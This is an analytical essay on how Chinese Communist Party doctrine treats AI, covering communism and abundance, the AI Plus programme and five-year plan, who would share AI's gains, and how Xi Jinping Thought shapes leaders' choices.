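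Wang describes possibilities and conditions for communism but does not predict when it will arrive, and expects it to take a long time. Wang argues that capitalism will not disappear by itself, that it will coexist with socialism for a long time, and that class struggle may even intensify. Reaching communism will require changes in ownership as well as technology. In the meantime, Wang wants China to regulate capital, including "intelligent capital", while still allowing it a reasonable return, a position almost any Chinese official could accept.

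Part of Wang's case is true only by definition. Wang says that a society with exploitation cannot count as a smart society, then concludes that capitalism can never build one. On the other side, Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* makes the equally sweeping claim that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. Germany led the world in chemicals and electrical engineering before 1914 under an emperor who appointed the government, so the record does not clearly support that claim. A handful of past cases also can't settle which system will make better use of AI.

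In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Varoufakis writes that AI has given a "mighty boost" to a minority of economists who had been on the sidelines. They rely on Marx's theory that only human labour creates economic value and that machines merely pass on the value of the labour that went into making them. Suppose a shirt takes an hour of labour, including the labour in the cloth and the machines. If automation cuts that to one minute, the shirt's value falls to a sixtieth, though the shirt is just as useful. When this happens in all industries at once, goods become plentiful and have almost no exchange value. On this theory, capitalist firms then fall into crisis because they depend on profit. The Chinese state can put long-term aims ahead of profit and automate production fully, which the economists see as the material basis for distribution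 by need.

Most economists outside this tradition reject the labour theory of value. They think prices reflect scarcity as well as effort, so a flat in central Shanghai would stay expensive even if robots built it for free. Land, energy and minerals would still need rationing, either by price or by officials. Varoufakis's evidence about the mood also comes mainly from conversations with economists he does not name.

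Other Marxists in China expect less from AI or fear it more. In April 2025 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research institute for the social sciences, held a seminar on AI and socialism. The speakers differed widely, according to Marxism Research Network's *The First 2025 Young Scholars Symposium of the Academy of Marxism* (2025). Liu Yongmou of Renmin University expected machines to replace labour, wanted limits on the technology, and warned that humans and machines would not necessarily both benefit from living alongside each other. Xu Haoqing, an economist at the academy, thought AI was starting to create jobs faster than it destroyed them, in which case wage labour would not end. Ren Limei, also of the academy, held that the future direction of AI "can only be socialism". According to the account, nobody suggested a date for communism.

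### Would abundance oblige the Party to declare communism near?

Even if AI fully developed socialist society within a few decades, the Party would not have to announce that communism was near. The Party says communism becomes possible "only when" socialist society is fully developed. This makes full development a requirement but leaves open whether there are others, and Marx set several others.

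| Marx's requirement | What very capable AI could do about it |
|---|---|
| Abundant wealth | Supply most of it, apart from scarce things such as land and rank |
| No opposition between mental and physical work | Do both kinds of work, though it is unclear whether Marx would count that |
| Work as "life's prime want" | Free people to choose their work, or leave them with none |
| All-round development of each person | Provide time and teaching, but not the liberty to use them |
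| Common ownership, needed from the first phase on | Nothing by itself; this depends on who owns the AI |

The Party also decides when its condition for communism has been met. It has not published a threshold for "fully developed and highly advanced", and it could always find a region, an age group or a branch of culture that was still behind. It could also cite the outside world, as Xi did in 2013 when he told officials to prepare for a long period of cooperation and rivalry with capitalist countries.

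AI poses a much bigger problem for the doctrine of the primary stage. The constitution justifies the stage and its length by saying that China "used to be economically and culturally lagging". If several years of 20 per cent growth made China rich and most of its work were automated, the Party could hardly keep saying that the country was in an early stage because it was once poor. The Party would also need to replace distribution according to work with some other rule for sharing income, whatever it called the resulting society, because few people could live on what they earned by working if machines did most of the work.

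The Party's most convenient course would be to declare the primary stage complete ahead of time and announce another stage of socialism, with its own tasks and no date for communism. This would resemble its revision of the timetable in 2017, and it would give officials something to work on after rejuvenation. The Party has little reason to declare communism near. It remembers the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and has studied the Soviet collapse closely, and once people started asking when communism would come, it would have no harder goal to set after it.

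A sincere leadership might still decide that AI had brought communism closer. Suppose a future general secretary had read Marx carefully, believed him, and saw Chinese factories running without workers. Deng's "dozens of generations" would then look like an estimate made in 1992, when China was poor, and the Party has revised estimates before. The constitution doesn't forbid such a leader from saying that communism could arrive sooner than expected.

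### Who would rule a society without a state?

Even with abundance, full communism would require the state to wither away, yet the Party insists on its own leadership in every field. Upholding that leadership is one of the Four Cardinal Principles, which the Party constitution calls the foundation for building the country. Jiang describes comprehensive Party leadership of the state as the core of Xi Jinping Thought.

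Mao wrote more frankly about the goal of communism than his successors have. His June 1949 essay *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship* said that parties and the state machinery would wither away once classes disappeared, and that Communists should work to bring this about. He added that they could not do it yet because imperialism, domestic reaction and classes still existed. Mao Zedong Thought remains one of the Party's guides to action, so in principle the Party still accepts that it will one day end.

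The main reply is still "not yet". The constitution says that a certain amount of class struggle will continue "for a long time to come", and while it does, a Marxist has a reason to keep the state. It also requires the Cardinal Principles "throughout the whole course of socialist modernization", which is a very long time but has an end, so in this respect the text is more modest than the Party's practice. The part of the reply about imperialism is a problem, because if the state must last until no hostile capitalist country remains, no amount of abundance or equality inside China could be enough to remove the need for it.

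Another reply is that the state has to grow strong before it can disappear. Stalin gave the classic version in 1930, when he said that the highest development of state power would prepare the conditions for its withering away. He admitted that this was contradictory and called the contradiction dialectical. The argument makes some sense, since common ownership of AI would require somebody able to take it from its present owners. But Stalin's state showed no signs of withering, though it had plenty of time to do so.

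The Party could also argue that it would not wither away, because its constitution describes it as the vanguard of the Chinese people and the Chinese nation as well as the working class, and a nation can outlast its classes. Engels left room for administration, so a Party that ran hospitals and power grids with AI could claim that it was only administering things. But in the 1960s the Chinese party attacked Khrushchev for calling the Soviet party a "party of the entire people", arguing that every party belongs to a class. Jiang still treats Khrushchev's idea as part of what ruined the Soviet Union. Jiang's own reading of communism gives the Party the easiest justification for continuing to exist, because an ideal that lives mainly in the hearts of Party members requires a Party.

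In Wang's essay, the "real community" comes after the state has withered away, but Wang does not say what happens to the Party along the way. Varoufakis asks whether the Chinese state would "wither away eagerly" or produce a parasitic elite that used AI to enrich itself. AI could help bring about either outcome, because it could do much of the routine checking that Lenin thought required a state, but it could also let a small group rule without the clerks, soldiers and police whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Scarcity matters too, because as long as there aren't enough flats in central Shanghai for everyone who wants one, somebody has to decide who needs them.

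If the Party meant to let the state wither, it could start before reaching full communism. It could let trade unions choose their own leaders or let courts decide cases without its supervision, and see whether order held. Since 2012 the Party has moved in the opposite direction, and in 2017 it wrote into its constitution that it leads everything.

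## What role does AI play in the Party's economic theory, and who would share the gains?

Communism may be centuries away, but the Party has a theory of how the economy should develop until then, and AI is a large part of it. In Marx's terms, AI is a productive force, so more of it should advance China's development. This creates two difficulties. Marx expected new productive forces to upset political orders, and the Party's main rule for sharing income assumes that people work.

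### New quality productive forces

Xi first spoke of new quality productive forces in September 2023, on a tour of Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province of ageing heavy industry. He defined them in January 2024 at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Party. Innovation leads these forces, and they free an economy from its old way of growing. They come from technical breakthroughs, better allocation of resources and the upgrading of industry. Their main sign is a large rise in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the old way of growing, a factory doubles its output by doubling its staff and machines. Xi wants growth like that of a factory that doubles its output with the same staff and equipment spending because an AI system plans production better.

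Chinese officials apply the term to electric vehicles, batteries and biotechnology as well as AI. In *Deeply Understand the Significant Value of the Theory*, Wang Yixin excludes any process that raises output by polluting heavily. Wang also writes that under the new theory, workers need to be better educated, the materials they work on include data, and their tools include AI, but people remain "the decisive factor".

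AGI would fit this scheme badly, because it could be the worker as well as the tool. The economist Zhibiao Liu, in *New Production Relations Driven by New Quality Productive Forces*, expects intelligent machines to become the core of production and asks whether they create value. For now he gives the usual Marxist answer, that only human labour does. But he concedes that the question would become "very complicated" if robots learned to improve themselves and produce new knowledge. Marxists have usually based the workers' claim to the product on the idea that workers create its value. If machines created that value, the Party would need another reason to give workers a share.

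At the same Politburo session, Xi said that new quality productive forces need new relations of production to match. According to Liu, Xi asked for reform of the economic and scientific systems and a better market, so that good resources could flow to new industries. This was less radical than the change of ownership a reader of Marx might expect, since relations of production include ownership. Liu reads it as a call for market reform, and wants leading scientists to hold majority stakes in technology companies. He also rejects the planned economy that Feng Xiang hoped AI would make possible. He argues that machines can't collect people's tacit knowledge, and that abolishing the market would also abolish the market data that the planners' AI relied on. More capable AI might learn some tacit knowledge by watching and questioning people, but the objection about market data is harder to answer.

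### AI Plus and the five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation.

| Year | Use of new smart devices and AI agents | What China should have achieved |
|---|---|---|
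| 2027 | Above 70 per cent | Broad integration of AI with the six fields |
| 2030 | Above 90 per cent | An "intelligent economy" that is a major source of growth |
| 2035 | No figure | A new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", in support of socialist modernization |

The percentages are less exact than they look, because the State Council does not define what they are percentages of. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the Berlin think tank MERICS, calls them aspirational. She reports that some observers see them as signals to officials and companies about where to put their efforts.

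The State Council promises "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and "profound transformations in the relations of production" in the first paragraph of its document. It proposes many measures for the first but few for the second. Those few include new ways for people and machines to work together, payment for people who supply data, and stock options for talented engineers. None of the document's milestones would change who owns the AI. The State Council wants everyone to share the benefits, but it sets no numerical target for this.

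The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, adopted the programme. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, thinks AI has gone from one priority among many to "the organizing logic" of China's industrial transformation. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other advanced technologies. In EUCLERA's translation, the plan would use AI to tutor pupils, help doctors in local clinics diagnose patients, and support the police. The plan also repeats the Party constitution's instruction to adapt the relations of production and the superstructure.

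### Does Beijing want AGI or AI in every factory?

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that the Party is seriously pursuing AGI. Jamestown, a Washington research group, traces the aim to a 2017 national AI plan that included research on general AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to explore "new paths toward AGI", including systems modelled on the brain, and Shanghai followed with its own programme in 2025. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Jamestown concludes that Beijing is trying to build the most advanced models and spread their use at the same time, and that each effort helps the other.

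Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean "artificial general intelligence" or the much more modest "general-purpose AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter replies that the term has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and prefers to translate it as "general-purpose AI". Another points out that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that a five-year plan usually affects which officials get promoted. "General-purpose AI" also does not suit the work of the Beijing institute. Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of human beings, which is close to what people in California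 mean by AGI.

Jamestown's argument is weaker on the central leadership than on the cities. It acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in his 2018 speech on AI. It treats the AI Plus targets as a benchmark for "applied AGI", but those targets concern devices and agents, and a country could meet them with AI far short of AGI. The relevant passage in the five-year plan is a single clause about exploring pathways towards general AI. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, notes that the government's 2026 work report did not mention AGI, and infers that Beijing considers it worth researching but not urgent.

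Most of the government's requests concern the use of AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the five-year plan prioritizes broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. In a separate manufacturing plan, which the Georgetown research centre CSET translated, the government wants industry to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models and to build specialized models for every sector. The five-year plan's drafters also do not seem to have expected AGI soon. They want the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 per cent of the economy in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030, and they expect ordinary growth overall. They would probably have chosen different figures if they had expected machines to do most intellectual work by 2030.

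The evidence therefore favours the view that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through industry and regards AGI as a research goal it would like to reach. But American export controls have also left China with fewer advanced chips than the United States. Kendra Schaefer, also in the DigiChina collection, explains several parts of the plan as attempts to get more out of scarce computing power. A government short of chips might concentrate on applications even if it badly wanted AGI, so we can't infer from Beijing's present choices what it would do with more chips. Those choices do suggest that officials have written their policies on work and income on the assumption that AI will be a tool, and have hardly begun on policies for AI that replaces most workers.

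### Could AI upset Party rule?

In Marx's theory of history, the productive forces that the Party wants to develop could eventually undermine it, because it belongs to the superstructure. India's World's *Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History*, a short opinion piece, calls this an "awkward corollary" of Xi's programme. If AI is as important as Xi believes, it should in time create pressure for a different kind of politics, in which the Party might be marginal.

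In the 1859 preface, however, Marx made a narrower claim, that a social order does not perish until it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. The philosopher G. A. Cohen built the best-known modern defence of the theory around this idea in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). On this reading, the Party is in danger only if its rule holds AI back. This condition makes it easier to judge the three replies that India's World attributes to unnamed Party theorists.

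One reply is that the Party guides history and can manage the change itself. There is some precedent for this. After 1978 the Party broke up the people's communes, let families farm their own plots, and later admitted private business owners as members. It stayed in power throughout these large changes in the relations of production. But Marx thought the resistance to change comes from people who profit from the old relations, so the reply works only if officials have no such interest of their own. Milovan Djilas, a Yugoslav communist leader who turned against the system, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that officials in communist states had in effect become an owning class, because they controlled the property and lived well from it. AI could make the property they control far more valuable. The reforms after 1978 left officials in charge, and many of them grew rich, so we can't infer from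 those reforms whether the Party would carry out one that deprived officials of their position.

Another reply, which has some evidence behind it, is that China's political system has already adapted and handles new technology with less disruption than democracies do. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, writing for DigiChina, reports that driverless taxis have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, though American companies began testing years earlier. She credits a hierarchy that can change laws, permits and local trials together once it decides that an industry matters. The same hierarchy can also do a lot of damage quickly. India's World reports that the crackdown on China's technology companies a few years ago wiped hundreds of billions off their value and frightened entrepreneurs. Marx's theory, moreover, is about changing who makes the rules, and writing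 good rules for taxis doesn't do that.

The remaining reply is to define the relations of production more narrowly, as the way individual companies organize work. The Party then only has to reform management, which it is already doing. Xi's remarks of January 2024 come close to this definition, since they are mostly about markets and the movement of resources. But the narrower definition doesn't resolve the difficulty, because the relations of production also include ownership and the division of income. Liu, who supports the Party's programme, uses the full definition and expects AI to bring a "fundamental revolution in ownership relations" that will require changes in the superstructure.

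The Party's best answer may be that its rule has so far helped the productive forces to grow, a point the article does not mention. In 2026, Chinese models were only months behind the American frontier. If Party rule began to hold AI back, because censors slowed research or investors feared another crackdown, Marx's theory would count against the Party. But the theory includes no timetable for change, and Marx himself was often wrong about timing.

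### Pay according to work, and common prosperity

The Party's main rule for sharing income is distribution according to work, which in today's China mostly means wages, with higher pay for more or better work. The Party also allows distribution according to factors of production, which lets people earn income by supplying capital, land, technology or data. A programmer who owns shares in her employer gets a salary under the first rule and dividends under the second.

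If AI did most of the work, wages would support few people, while whoever owned the AI could claim a large income as the supplier of a factor of production. Liu expects wealth to become more concentrated because intelligent machines need a huge initial investment, the first companies into a market can dominate it, and a few experts can demand enormous pay. He warns of a serious economic and social crisis if the rules for sharing income don't change, and proposes adding a third principle, distribution according to social responsibility. His proposal to give scientists majority stakes would reward people who are already doing well, but he also wants taxes and social security to reduce inequality.

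Common prosperity is the Party's answer to inequality. Xi set it out most fully in an August 2021 speech, which *Qiushi* printed that October. He wanted prosperity for everyone, reached in stages, and ruled out making everyone equal. The main tools are wages, then taxes and social security, and then donations by companies and rich people. He also warned against "welfarism", meaning benefits so generous that they support lazy people, and said the government should not promise too much even when China is more developed and has more money.

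That last remark matters for a world with AGI because it concerns a richer China. Xi had a financial reason and a moral reason for his warning. On the financial side, a few months later he cited Latin American governments that had promised more than they could pay for and then found benefits hard to cut. Very productive AI would weaken this reason, since a government with several times the income could keep much larger promises. More money does not weaken the moral reason, that people ought to earn what they get, but calling people lazy makes sense only if there is work they could do. A leadership that took Xi's warning literally might keep benefits low even in an economy with few jobs, while one that took it as advice for the 2020s could drop it.

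The Party's conduct so far suggests that it takes the warning seriously. In 2023, the basic pension for rural people and others without a formal job averaged a little over 200 yuan (about 30 dollars) a month. China could have afforded more, and many Chinese economists had urged the government to pay more, partly because households that feel insecure save too much instead of spending.

### Chinese proposals for the jobless

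*The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, by Yang Tianyu, contains the most detailed Chinese proposal among recent Marxist writings. Yang argues that whether AI widens inequality depends on who owns it. Under capitalism, Yang says, the usual remedies fail. Taxing companies to fund a basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, reduces their profits, so they replace more workers with AI to restore them. More people then need the payment, and taxes have to rise again. Shorter working hours also fail, because owners won't pay nearly the same wage for much less work.

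According to Yang, the Chinese state could pay a basic income from the profits of its own companies, with only a limited rise in taxes. It could also top up social insurance for people in casual work, order all companies to shorten the working day, and finance citizens' creative projects in return for part of the proceeds. Yang shares Xi's worry about idleness and says that basic income under capitalism is likely to "cultivate idleness". Yang calls that kind of basic income "social welfare", but describes the Chinese version as "capital returns", a dividend that citizens would receive as owners of the state's companies. The difference is only in name, since both would be paid in the same way and without conditions. But the name could matter politically, because a general secretary who had rejected welfarism could pay people a dividend without contradicting himself.

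Yang writes that nothing in China's institutions prevents a basic income. Funding one would be difficult, though. In 2024 the Chinese state collected less than 700 billion yuan, or under 500 yuan per person, through the budget that receives profits from state companies. These companies keep most of what they earn, and their managers presumably want to keep doing so. Private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also build many of China's best models, so profits from AI may not reach the state unless it taxes these companies or takes a stake in them. Feng Xiang's proposal to nationalize AI would solve this last problem, but it could slow down the companies producing the wealth.

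The proposal for a shorter working day has a different weakness. Yang calculates that cutting the week from 40 hours to 20 would double the number of jobs. This holds if the amount of work that only people can do stays fixed, but AGI would keep reducing it. Yang is also confident that the Party could make every company comply, but if it has that power, it has not used it much. The legal standard is already 40 hours, yet official statistics put the average week of company employees at about 49 hours in 2024.

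Official policy is more cautious than these proposals and is mostly about keeping people in work. In AI Plus, the State Council wants AI to go first into dangerous jobs and those that employers can't fill. It also wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer investment towards fields that create jobs. The five-year plan, in EUCLERA's translation, adds checks on how major projects affect employment, a system for preventing mass unemployment, and a promise of at least one job for every household that has none. Its only sentence on AI's effect on jobs calls for responding "in a holistic way". Arcesati observes that the risk of unemployment from AI has entered official debate only slowly.

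Courts have gone further in some cases. Press reports in 2026 described Chinese courts ruling for workers whose employers had dismissed them because AI could do their jobs. Chinese law lets a company end a contract when the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed greatly and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The courts reportedly reasoned that installing AI is the company's own decision, so it doesn't count as such a change. A worker with ten years' service would normally get ten months' pay after a lawful dismissal, and can claim twenty after an unlawful one or ask for the job back. The rulings make it more expensive to replace workers but don't forbid companies to use AI. They don't help graduates whom no company hires, and they do little for couriers who never had an employment contract. Chinese court decisions don't formally bind other courts, although judges often follow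 cases that higher courts have publicized.

### Dividing an output of 300

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 a year, workers receive 50 in wages and the owners of capital receive the other 50. The state owns 40 per cent of the capital, so it receives 20 and private owners receive 30. AI then triples output to 300, but most of the work no longer needs people, and labour's share falls to 10 per cent. Total wages drop from 50 to 30. The owners of capital receive the other 270, of which 108 goes to the state and 162 to private owners.

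What the workers end up with depends on what the state does next. In the table, "workers" includes people who have lost their jobs.

| Who owns the capital, and what the state does | Workers | Private owners | Left with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State owns 40%, keeps its income | 30 | 162 | 108 |
| State owns 40%, pays workers 20 | 50 | 162 | 88 |
| State owns 40%, pays workers everything | 138 | 162 | 0 |
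| The same, plus a tax of 12 on private owners | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| State owns nothing and taxes nothing | 30 | 270 | 0 |
| State owns nothing, taxes owners at 40% and pays workers the proceeds | 138 | 162 | 0 |

The state could restore the workers' old income with less than a fifth of the 108 it receives. If it wanted workers to keep half of the larger output, even all 108 would be slightly too little, and it would have to tax private owners as well. The state would receive only 81 if it owned 30 per cent. The economists Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the public share of China's wealth fell from about 70 per cent in 1978 to about 30 per cent in 2015.

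The last row weakens Yang's argument that socialism has a special advantage here. A government that owned no companies could give workers the same 138 by taxing capital income at 40 per cent. High taxes can drive investment abroad or into hiding, and a state that already owns the capital partly avoids this problem. But such a state may run its companies badly, and it can keep the profits without a legislature voting for a tax. Public ownership gives the Party the means to share the gains, but the Party would still have to choose to do so.

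Party doctrine gives the Party much freedom in that decision. Distribution according to work entitles workers to the 30 in wages, though these might be divided very unequally. If only a fifth of the workforce kept their jobs, each would earn three times as much as before and everyone else nothing. Distribution according to factors justifies the 162 for private owners. The 108 officially belongs to the whole people, but the doctrine does not require the state to pay it out in cash. Common prosperity is a reason to pay out a good deal of it, but the warning against welfarism is a reason to pay out less.

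The five-year plan is more specific than the doctrine. In it, the government promises that pay will rise in line with labour productivity. Labour's share of output is pay per worker divided by output per worker, so if the government kept this promise, the share could not fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The government also promises that household income will grow in step with the economy. In the example, households received 80 before AI, counting both wages and private profits, so they should receive 240 afterwards. They get 192, so the state would have to pay out 48 to make up the difference. But the income target is an average, and neither promise is among the plan's binding targets.

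The Party would also have a practical reason to pay households. Liu points out that machines can produce almost without limit but people can buy only what they can afford, so an economy that automates without raising incomes will have goods that nobody buys. China already suffers from weak demand, and paying the 108 to households would help. But the state could instead buy the extra output itself, by spending the 108 on data centres, power stations and warships.

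## What is Xi Jinping Thought, and does it guide what leaders do?

Whether the Party shared the gains from AI or spent them on warships would depend on what its leaders wanted. Officially, they follow Xi Jinping Thought, but scholars who have read it closely disagree about whether it guides their decisions or whether ambition for China and the wish to stay in power explain those decisions better.

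### What the doctrine contains

Xi's doctrine fills hundreds of speeches and articles. In his 2017 congress report, he summarized it in fourteen points, the first of which is Party leadership over all work. Xi likes to quote Mao's line that the Party leads everything "east, west, south, north, and center". CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, compared the Party constitutions of 2017 and 2022 and found that the Party had added a clause calling itself "the highest political leadership power" and had given members a duty to uphold the authority of Xi and the Central Committee.

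Another claim of Xi Jinping Thought is that development should be people-centred. In its constitution, the Communist Party of China promises that development will be "for the people", rely on them, and share its benefits among them. This does not mean that people choose the policies. In Chiu, Kardon and Kelly's *The Life of the Party* (2025), a collection of essays on the Party's first century, Anthony Saich calls the Party's relationship with the people an extreme form of trusteeship, in which the Party knows what is in their best interests.

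The Party also wants to "promote development while ensuring security", so it may reject something that would help the economy but create a dangerous dependence or a rival source of power. According to Chiu and colleagues, Xi's security doctrine treats internal threats as the most pressing.

Finally, Xi combines Marxism with China's "fine traditional culture", and the Party decides which parts of the tradition count as fine. These include Confucian respect for harmony and order and, in practice, the ancient legalist view that rulers should use law to control others without being bound by it themselves.

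These claims can conflict. Independent trade unions would probably raise wages, which sounds people-centred, but they would also be outside the Party's control. The doctrine has no formula for weighing one claim against another. Since the Party leads everything, it settles such conflicts itself, and it has never allowed independent unions.

### Its status, and who writes it

Xi Jinping Thought is one of the Party's six official guides to action, alongside the doctrines of Marx and Lenin, Mao, Deng, Jiang and Hu. The Party added it to its own constitution in 2017, and the legislature added it to the state constitution in 2018. Since 2021, schools have used textbooks on it, starting in primary school. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Victor Shih, who studies China's elite at the University of California, San Diego, says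 Chinese universities have increased their ideology requirements. Students now take a yearly class on the government's position on current issues, called "Situation and Policy". Shih adds that science students can graduate without learning anything about supply and demand, so the Party's doctrine may be the only theory of society that some future officials ever study.

Xi doesn't write most of Xi Jinping Thought himself. The lead drafter is Wang Huning, a former academic who also worked on the doctrines of Jiang and Hu. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, of SOAS in London, argue that the ideas are still Xi's in a roundtable on their book about him (Lampton, Brown and colleagues' *Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung’s The Political Thought of Xi Jinping*, 2024). They point out that Xi approves every document issued in his name, and that a drafter who slipped in ideas he disliked would be committing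 "career suicide". Wang has served three leaders with different outlooks, so his texts are good evidence of what each leader wanted to hear, but not of what Wang believes.

### Three accounts of what moves the leaders

Kevin Rudd gives doctrine the largest role. In *On Xi Jinping* (2024), he argues that Xi has moved politics to the "Leninist left" (more discipline and central control), economics to the "Marxist left" (more state intervention and less emphasis on growth at any cost), and foreign policy to the "nationalist right". In Foreign Affairs, he writes that under Xi, "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around". But in a talk published by China Books Review (2024), Rudd called ideology part of Xi's answer to the trauma of the Soviet collapse, which would also fit a leader who valued Marxism only for its usefulness.

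*The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (Tsang and Cheung, 2024) argues that Xi puts national power first. It identifies the end goal of Xi Jinping Thought as national rejuvenation by 2050 at the latest, and summarizes his programme as one strong country and one patriotic people, with one ideology, one party and one leader. It also argues that Xi takes what he finds useful from Marx and ignores the rest, and that his economic policy puts the nation's strength ahead of socialism.

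The remaining account is that the leaders mainly want to stay in power. Tsang and Cheung partly share this view. They describe Xi's doctrine as "mostly, if not exclusively, about the security of the regime and its core leader". In their reply to Lampton and colleagues, they say Xi's hold on power matters more to him than the China dream. Their book therefore supports both accounts, and the two accounts differ only when strengthening China would weaken its rulers.

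Xi's own position can also conflict with the Party's survival. Deng's successors followed rules on retirement and shared decisions among several leaders. Tsang and Cheung think these arrangements made the Party more durable. Xi replaced them with rule by one man, and in 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on his presidency. A leader who cared most about the Party's long-term survival would probably have kept the rules, unless he thought nobody else could save the Party.

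Blanchette (2024), in *Is Xi Jinping a Marxist?*, compares Rudd's book with Tsang and Cheung's and mostly sides against Rudd. He points out that Xi used his political capital to transform national security, the army and Party discipline against stiff opposition, but did far less about taxes, schools or health care. Xi's government also jails labour activists and Marxist students. But Blanchette concedes that ideology shapes how Xi sees the world. Historians who gained access to Soviet and Chinese archives from the Cold War found that leaders had made important decisions for ideological reasons.

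The lack of redistribution is weaker evidence against sincere Marxism than it looks, because a sincere Marxist who believed China was still in the primary stage of socialism would also build up industry first and redistribute wealth later. The jailing of students is harder to reconcile with sincere Marxism, although Lenin also jailed many socialists who disagreed with him.

The three accounts lead to different expectations for a world in which AI had removed both scarcity and domestic threats.

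| What moves the leaders | What they would do with the wealth | What they would do with censorship and the police |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Change ownership and distribution, and announce a new stage of socialism | Keep teaching Marxism, but use less force if they judged that class struggle was over |
| National power and Xi's programme | Pay for comfort at home and put much of the surplus into technology, arms and influence abroad | Keep whatever helps to mobilize the country and drop what slows it down |
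| Staying in power | Share as much as stability requires, which might be very little | Relax if they felt safe, and otherwise keep watching, especially one another |

The expectations in the last row are the least certain. AI could end both the leaders' fear of rebellion and their need for people's work and taxes. Completely secure leaders could safely be generous and tolerant but would gain nothing by it, so their behaviour would depend on what else they cared about. The leaders might also never feel secure, because their most dangerous rivals would be colleagues who wanted control of the same AI.

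### The technology firms

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise about $34 billion. Ten days before the halt, its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized the country's banks and financial regulators in a speech. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, Ma's online retailer, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. That July regulators ordered app stores to remove the app of Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it listed in New York. They fined Didi 8 billion yuan a year later.

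Yan Bennett, another contributor to the roundtable by Lampton and colleagues, gives a doctrinal explanation. She thinks Xi wanted to curb the excesses of capitalism and return to more modest socialist values. Someone who stressed national power would say that Xi wanted engineers and investors to move from shopping and games to chips and machinery. Leaders who mainly wanted to stay in power would have worried about the companies' data, payment systems and media holdings, and about a billionaire who lectured regulators in public.

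Some of the regulators' complaints were ordinary. Alibaba did restrict competition, and American and European authorities were pursuing their own technology companies at the time. But the campaign left ownership mostly alone and hardly changed the relations of production. The founders kept their shares, and workers gained no say in running the companies. Officials eased off as growth slowed in 2022, and in February 2025 Xi received Ma and other founders at a public meeting. The political scientist Meg Rithmire, in the collection by Chiu and colleagues, describes a longer pattern she calls "rule by market", in which the Party accommodates capitalists while they are useful and punishes them when they become too independent. That pattern fits a concern for power better than a concern for socialism, though it doesn't show whether the concern is for the Party's power or China's.

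### The tutoring ban

In July 2021 the Party and the government ordered companies that taught school subjects after hours to become non-profits, and barred them from raising money on stock markets and from teaching on weekends, on public holidays or during school vacations. The stated aims were to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents. New Oriental, one of the largest of these companies, dismissed about 60,000 people that year.

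Rudd's account fits the tutoring ban well. The ban took profit out of a basic service and destroyed a great deal of private wealth, as a socialist might wish. A desire for national power could also explain it, because the birth rate was falling and many parents blamed the cost of education. A desire to stay in power explains it less well, because tutoring companies were no political threat and the ban put many young graduates out of work, which rulers afraid of unrest would normally avoid. The ban may have pleased parents, but some were upset to lose the lessons.

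Even so, the tutoring ban is weak evidence that Xi wants equality. He left the competitive entrance exams in place, so families still wanted tutors, and richer ones could hire them privately at higher prices. A government mainly interested in equal opportunity could have spent more on rural schools. But the ban does suggest that the leaders will sometimes accept real economic losses for a social aim that has little to do with their own safety.

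### The Nvidia H200

The H200 is an American chip for training and running AI. It isn't Nvidia's newest, but MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* says it is more than six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Washington had previously approved for China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow exports, but Beijing hesitated. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* describes reports that officials soon afterwards told customs to stop H200s at the border, though it was unclear whether the order was permanent.

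In July 2026 Chinese officials relented in part and told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. By late 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland, as CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the unofficial market, the price of an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year.

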